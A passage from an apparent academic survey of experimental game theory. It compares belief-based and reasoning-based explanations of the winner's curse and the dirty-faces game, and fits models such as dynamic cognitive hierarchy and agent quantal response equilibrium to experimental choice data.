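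Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A Comment on “Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?”*, argued that Ivanov and colleagues had misused theoretical arguments and that belief-based models are compatible with some of their observations. Continued overbidding can be a best reply. If a subject bid 10 on every signal in part 1, she will lose every auction in part 2 with any bid below 10. Losing is the best she can do, so a bid of 9 on a signal of 4 is a best reply. Ivanov and colleagues allowed for this when they counted best replies, and most bids still did not qualify.

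They also listed ways to save theories like cursed equilibrium. Subjects might follow a fixed rule of thumb, such as bidding the object's average value given their signal. They might overlook the link between signals and bids even when the bids are their own. Or they might know how the opponent bids but fail to adjust their estimate of the object's value for what winning reveals. This last explanation abandons the formal definition of cursed equilibrium and treats cursedness as a failure of inference.

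*Decomposing the Winner's Curse* (2025), by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa, also had subjects bid against their own past behaviour. Cohen and Li cite the experiment against the literal reading of cursed beliefs, under which a cursed player would have to believe that her own earlier bids had nothing to do with her signals. They also list it among those that attribute the winner's curse largely to failures of *contingent thinking*, or reasoning about events one has to imagine. Their cursed rationalizability likewise treats the curse as an error of inference rather than a false forecast.

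### What the change in play measures

If subjects believe the description of the computer, the errors they still make against it cannot be failures of mutual consistency. The difference between their play against humans and against the computer then measures how much of the error comes from beliefs about others.

By this measure, beliefs explain little of the winner's curse in Ivanov and colleagues' auction or of the failures in Grehl and Tutić's version of the dirty-faces game. They explain more in Chen and colleagues' guessing games, where 84% of subjects fell short of the top level when playing against recorded choices and 70% did when playing against robots. The 14-point difference is about a sixth of the 84%.

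The measure can understate the role of beliefs because some people have both limited reasoning and mistaken beliefs about their opponent. Suppose Ann cannot work out what Bob's silence means, and also doubts that he would have spoken up if her face were clean. Replacing Bob with a rational program removes her doubt, but she still waits, so we would attribute her whole error to limited reasoning. Only people who can reason well enough will play differently once the doubt is gone, so the share of players with mistaken beliefs could be much larger than the change in play suggests.

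A change in play also does not prove that the beliefs were wrong. If a subject expects a recorded guess of 30 and the fraction is 1/2, her best guess is 15. Most people do not guess 1, so she may well have correctly predicted that her opponents would depart from equilibrium. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to measure how well subjects judge the population they face. That would require comparing each choice with the best reply to what the opponents actually did.

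The robot treatment also tests Liu's suggestion that players at low levels may merely doubt their opponents. Some of Chen and colleagues' subjects reasoned further against robots, so their choices against people had understated their ability. The majority stayed below the third level against robots and probably could not go further, provided they believed the description of the robots.

### Trust, understanding and social motives

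Subjects may not understand or believe what the experimenter tells them. Chen and colleagues' description of the robots is abstract and refers to itself, and they concede that it might confuse some people and teach others how to solve the game. They suggest a control treatment in which subjects read the description but play against people. Explaining the equilibrium or the computer's exact strategy, as other experimenters have done, is easier to follow but reveals more of the solution.

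If a subject distrusts the description, she keeps her mistaken beliefs, and the experimenter will misread them as poor reasoning. This is less of a worry in Ivanov and colleagues' second treatment, where subjects could see their opponent's whole strategy on the screen. The share of overbidders who kept overbidding was 56% in both that treatment and the baseline.

Habit is a more plausible objection to that result. The second part came straight after the first, with no feedback in between, so subjects may have repeated their bids without thinking about the new opponent. But habit cannot explain why subjects who could not bid below their signals overbid just as much in the first part.

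People may also try less hard against a machine. Chen and colleagues mention Go, where players who think a computer is unbeatable might give up and move at random. Their subjects did better against robots, but they leave open whether this would hold in other games.

Replacing people with a computer also removes the wish to be fair, to compete or to tease. In Grehl and Tutić's experiment, beliefs about others are irrelevant to an X-player who sees no other X, yet 95% of such players named their type at once when playing with the algorithm and only 78% when playing with people. Grehl and Tutić think the 24 players who held back with people enjoyed fooling their partners. Of the 92 people they could have misled, 71 went on to call themselves X by mistake. All but one of the 24 then named their own type correctly, and they had given up only a 5% chance of winning 50 cents. An experimenter who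 compared the two versions without looking at this case could mistake teasing for a failure of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' recorded opponents avoid this problem, and so do Bayer and Renou's human experts, who are known to reason well. Simply telling subjects that they face a computer does not, because people also have beliefs about how a machine will play. As its title indicates, the 2025 study of large language models found that people expect such opponents to be rational and cooperative.

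## Fitting rival models to the same choices

Almost every experiment records choices, but few also record beliefs or replace the opponent with a program. A researcher who has only choices can find the parameter values at which each of several models makes those choices most likely, then compare how well the models fit.

### Noisy choices with correct beliefs

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) in 1998 for games with successive moves. In its usual *logit* form, a player at information set I takes action a with probability

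P(a | I) = e^{λU(a)} / Σ_b e^{λU(b)},

where b runs over the available actions. U(a) is the payoff she expects if she takes a now and makes her later choices with her usual noise. The number λ measures her precision. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she comes close to always taking the best action.

In the earlier crisis game example, a player 2 expects −1.4 from escalating and −1 from conceding. She escalates 40% of the time if λ is 1 and 12% if λ is 5. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so the size of λ depends on the units of payoff.

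Her beliefs are still correct, because players in a quantal response equilibrium take each other's mistakes into account, as *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) puts it. In the dirty-faces game, suppose Ann knows that Bob claims in period 1 with probability 71% if he sees a clean face and 20% if he sees a dirty one. If he waits, she infers by Bayes' rule that her face is dirty with probability 85%. With the payoffs in Bayer and Chan's experiment, claiming is then worth only 0.05 to her, in units where a wrong claim in period 1 loses her 1. At λ = 7.66 she claims only 59% of the time, even though her beliefs about Bob are correct.

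### How to compare fits

A model gives each observed choice a probability. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood* of the data, and researchers report its logarithm. Log-likelihoods are negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. Bayer and Chan's two-player data contain 690 choices, so a model that gave every choice a probability of one half would have a log-likelihood of −478.

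The *likelihood ratio test* applies when one model is a special case of another. The larger model always fits at least as well, so the test checks whether the improvement is more than chance would be likely to produce. With one extra parameter, the improvement is significant at the usual 5% level if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84.

The *Vuong test* can compare two models when neither is a special case of the other. It takes the difference between the log-probabilities the two models assign to each choice, then divides the average difference by its standard error. A result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant.

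### Bayer and Chan's data

In *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, Lin fitted three models to the two-player data: the dynamic cognitive hierarchy (DCH), AQRE, and the older static cognitive hierarchy, in which level-0 players pick a complete plan at random. Both hierarchies assume that players' levels follow a Poisson distribution.

| What the player sees | Choices | Claimed | DCH | Static hierarchy | AQRE |
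|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean face, period 1 | 123 | 94% | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| Clean face, period 2 | 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Dirty face, period 1 | 391 | 21% | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Dirty face, period 2 | 170 | 62% | 50% | 48% | 59% |
| Log-likelihood | 690 | | −360.75 | −381.46 | −368.38 |

Fitting DCH gave a mean level of 1.269, which Lin used to design his own experiment. DCH fits clearly better than the static hierarchy (Vuong statistic 6.5). It also fits better than AQRE, but not significantly (Vuong statistic 1.46, p = 0.144).

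DCH and AQRE score almost the same overall because each fits better in a different situation. DCH leads by about 18 points on choices made after seeing a clean face, but a player who sees one knows that her own face is dirty without predicting what her partner will do, so her beliefs about her partner should not matter. AQRE leads by about 11 points on choices made after seeing a dirty face, where those beliefs do matter.

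DCH fits better because it assumes that a minority of players choose at random and the rest make no mistakes, which suits an easy decision that 94% get right. In AQRE everyone has the same λ, and a λ low enough to explain the hard decisions produces too many errors on the easy one. The choices of the few players who saw a clean face and still reached period 2 also favour DCH. Half of them failed to claim a second time, as random players would, while AQRE predicts that most would correct their mistake. There were only six such choices, but in Lin's own step-by-step treatment, 9 of 16 also failed to claim a second time.

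In Bayer and Chan's groups of three, AQRE fit slightly better than DCH (−565.05 against −575.30), but again the difference was not significant. The estimated mean level fell to 0.370, which would mean that 69% of these players chose at random. Forcing one mean level on both group sizes lowers the log-likelihood of DCH by 20.9 points, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 41.7, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. Lin concludes that both sophistication and precision vary with the complexity of the game. If so, a mean level estimated in one game is a poor predictor of the mean level in another.

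### Adding noise to the models

In Lin's own experiment, some subjects played step by step and others chose a plan in advance. To fit their choices, he added noise to the other models too. In *quantal DCH*, levels 1 and above follow the logit formula instead of best responding. In *quantal CSE*, players are cursed to a degree χ and also follow the logit formula. Each model has two parameters. Quantal DCH reduces to DCH when there is no noise, and quantal CSE reduces to AQRE when χ is zero.

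| Treatment and model | Mean level | Precision λ | Cursedness χ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step: quantal DCH | 1.309 | 12.4 | | −634.72 |
| Step by step: DCH | 0.277 | | | −671.78 |
| Step by step: quantal CSE | | 5.7 | 0.101 | −648.36 |
| Step by step: AQRE | | 5.5 | | −648.40 |
| Single plan: quantal DCH | 0.388 | 1,774.5 | | −1100.76 |
| Single plan: DCH | 0.389 | | | −1100.76 |
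| Single plan: quantal CSE | | 8.7 | 1.000 | −1167.68 |
| Single plan: AQRE | | 3.8 | | −1211.08 |

Scores can be compared only within a treatment, because the treatments contain different numbers of choices. Quantal DCH fits significantly better than quantal CSE in both treatments.

In the step-by-step treatment, the estimated mean level rises from 0.277 to 1.309 once strategic players can make mistakes. Without noise, only level-0 players claim in period 1 after seeing a dirty face, and they do so half the time. Since 31% of such choices were claims, fitting these choices alone requires about 63% of players to be level 0. Subjects also claimed in period 2 in games where DCH predicts that strategic players keep waiting, which raises the estimated share of level-0 players to 76%.

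If the model allows noisy choices, strategic players can make blind claims when they lose little by doing so. In one of Lin's games, a blind claim loses only 0.067 on average, and a level-1 player makes it about 30% of the time at λ = 12.4. In another, it loses 0.183, and she makes it about 9% of the time. Allowing for noise lowers the estimated share of level-0 players to 27%, close to the 28% in the fit to Bayer and Chan's data.

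In the single-plan treatment, the estimated λ is so large that strategic players make almost no mistakes, and the mean level stays near 0.39. The population is then 68% random players, 26% level-1 players who always wait after seeing a dirty face, and 6% everyone else. This matches the many subjects who chose "always wait". But the model, which fits best of the four, also implies that only 44% of those who saw a clean face would plan to claim at once. In fact 81% did, a gap of 37 points on the easiest decision in the game.

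### Are wrong forecasts the main cause?

Lin concludes from these fits that wrong forecasts are the main cause of the gap between the treatments. This conclusion is stronger than the estimates justify, though quantal DCH does fit both treatments better than a rival model with as many parameters.

He fitted the models separately to each treatment. If DCH explained the gap between treatments, the same distribution of levels should predict play in both, because only the presentation of the game differs. Instead, the estimated share of random players is 27% in one group of Irvine undergraduates and 68% in the other. Much of the gap is therefore fitted by letting the parameters vary between treatments. Fitting both treatments with one set of parameters would be a harder and more relevant test.

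A good score for DCH is not evidence of wrong forecasts either. Level-0 players do not best respond to anything, so classifying 68% of subjects as random means explaining most of their behaviour by failures of best response. The level-1 players do have wrong forecasts, but in the single-plan treatment a fully cursed player who made no mistakes would choose exactly as they do, claiming at once after seeing a clean face and always waiting after seeing a dirty one. Quantal CSE may fit worse in that treatment only because it gives everybody the same λ, so it cannot combine careless players with exact ones.

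In the step-by-step treatment, adding noise improves the fit more than adding levels. Adding noise to DCH raises the log-likelihood by 37 points, while replacing AQRE with quantal DCH raises it by 14. Plain DCH has a log-likelihood 23 points lower than AQRE, though each model has one parameter.

Noise alone can also produce a gap between treatments. If every subject chose at random, the gap in period 2 would be 30 points in all six games. In five of them, that is closer to the observed gap than the calibrated DCH prediction is. Subjects were plainly not choosing at random, but the direction of the gap does not show that they misjudged each other.

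Hu and colleagues show that AQRE predicts differences between methods in centipede games as well, partly because a player who commits to a plan gives less weight to mistakes at points she is unlikely to reach. Suppose a mistake would lower her payoff by 0.4 and λ is 5. If she faces the decision directly, she chooses correctly 88% of the time. If she plans for it in advance and expects to reach it one time in ten, the mistake lowers her payoff by 0.04 on average, and she chooses the right plan over the wrong one only 55% of the time.

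The paper's summary, Result 4, conflicts with its text in two places. In the text, quantal CSE fits the step-by-step data significantly better than plain DCH (p = 0.0245), but in Result 4 the difference is insignificant. Result 4 also reports failures of Bayesian inference in both treatments, but the estimate of χ in the step-by-step treatment is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.78). The text matches the reported test statistics in both cases, so it is more reliable.

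### Models missing from the comparison

The estimate of χ is about 0.1 when subjects watch their partner wait and 1 when they have to imagine it. CSE does not explain why cursedness would change in this way. Sequential cursed equilibrium (SCE), whose players misread only actions they have not seen, could account for both treatments with one value of its parameter, but the paper does not fit it. A version of SCE with noise would be the natural competitor to quantal DCH.

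Schipper and Zhou's strong level-k thinking is also missing from the comparison. It predicts that players who see a dirty face will either claim in period 2 or never claim, which resembles the step-by-step data. But it predicts the same behaviour when subjects choose plans, so it would need further assumptions to explain the difference between the two treatments.

Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied experts playing sequential games against inexperienced opponents. The experts exploited their opponents' weakness at backward induction, both when told of it and when they inferred it from earlier play. Rampal's model, in which players look only a limited distance ahead and are unsure how far their opponents look, fitted better than either level-k or quantal response, so a comparison of only those two would have left out the best-fitting model.

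### One choice rate, several explanations

Even with a complete list of models, there would be a problem of *identification*, because different parameter values can imply the same data. If 60% of players claim in some situation, the logit formula implies that λ times the payoff advantage of claiming equals ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, but this does not determine either factor. With a reward of 1/4 and ignoring discounting, the advantage is 1.25μ − 1, where μ is the probability the player assigns to her face being dirty. A claim rate of 60% is then compatible with a fairly careful player who is unsure of her face (λ = 8, μ = 0.84) or a careless one who is nearly certain (λ = 2, μ = 0.96).

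AQRE assumes that beliefs are correct and that λ is the same in every decision, while quantal DCH assumes Poisson levels and random level-0 players. The estimates of beliefs are only as reliable as these assumptions. The logit formula is also an assumption. *S Equilibrium* (2023) notes that quantal response equilibrium permits any continuous rule that gives every option some chance and favours better ones. In one of its examples, the logit rule allows only a curve of possible choice rates, while the full set of rules allows a region. Rejecting logit AQRE therefore does not rule out noisy play with correct beliefs.

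Lin also fits the models to overall claim rates without tracking who made which choice, so a subject can count as level 0 in one game and level 3 in the next without worsening the fit. Each subject played 12 or 14 games, and treating those choices as independent probably makes the tests look more decisive than they are. Fitting one fixed level to each subject across all games would use the information about individuals that is lost in the overall rates.

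### Changing one feature at a time

Schipper and Zhou prefer comparing models that differ in one feature to running a horse race between models, because a difference in fit then shows whether that feature matters. They apply this approach to three earlier experiments without private information about payoffs. In each, player 1 either takes a sure payoff or enters a game in which both players choose between two actions and each prefers a different equilibrium.

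A player 2 who sees player 1 enter can infer that he gave up the sure payoff because he expects more, and is aiming for his favourite equilibrium. Strong rationalizability, which assumes strong belief in rationality and does not fix players' first forecasts, leads to this outcome. Strong level-k thinking with random level-0 behaviour does not lead to it in two of the experiments, because a level-1 player 1 expects a random opponent and takes the sure payoff, so a player 2 who sees player 1 enter concludes that he is random.

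| Experiment | Player 1 took the sure payoff | Player 1 entered and aimed for his favourite | Player 2 accommodated him | Player 2 acted as if he were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balkenborg and Nagel (2016) | 88% | 2% | 57% | 43% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) | 62% | 36% | 78% | 22% |

Strong level-k thinking does better for player 1 and strong rationalizability does better for player 2. Schipper and Zhou suggest that it is natural to assume an opponent plays randomly before the opponent has moved, but not after a revealing move. This is a problem for any model that gives everyone the same starting point, including DCH.

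Their reanalysis of a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues is less informative. They report that 92% of player 2s chose the action that a level-3 player would choose after inferring player 1's intention from his entry. But a level-2 player would choose the same action without that inference, so the choice cannot measure how many people inferred player 1's intention.

Small differences in preferences can also overturn a level-k prediction. In one of their examples, entering is worth 2.5 to a level-1 player, so he enters if the sure payoff is 2 but not if it is 3. Strong rationalizability gives the same prediction in both cases. Experimenters control the money but not how much people value it, so a subject who slightly dislikes an unequal split could look like a subject of a different level.

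### Levels that rise with practice

The estimates above also assume that the distribution of levels stays the same throughout an experiment. *A dynamic level-K model in sequential games* (Ho and Su, 2013) lets the distribution change. Its players choose from a hierarchy of rules, in which each rule is the best reply to the one below and the highest is backward induction. A player picks a rule based on her best guess about the rules others use, and updates that guess with what she saw in past games.

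Ho and Su's model explains two patterns in centipede games. Players violate backward induction less when it takes fewer steps (limited induction), and they move towards it with repetition. The model also captured the violations in two bargaining experiments. In a fixed-level model, the change with repetition would have to appear as noise, or as a mixture of low levels early on and high levels later. Separate estimates for the early and late games would show whether Lin's subjects changed in this way.

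The model is limited because it does not let players learn during a game and always converges to backward induction with enough repetition. Bayer and Chan's pairs, who got poor feedback, improved only slightly over 14 rounds, so a model of rising levels would have to allow for players learning little in some games.
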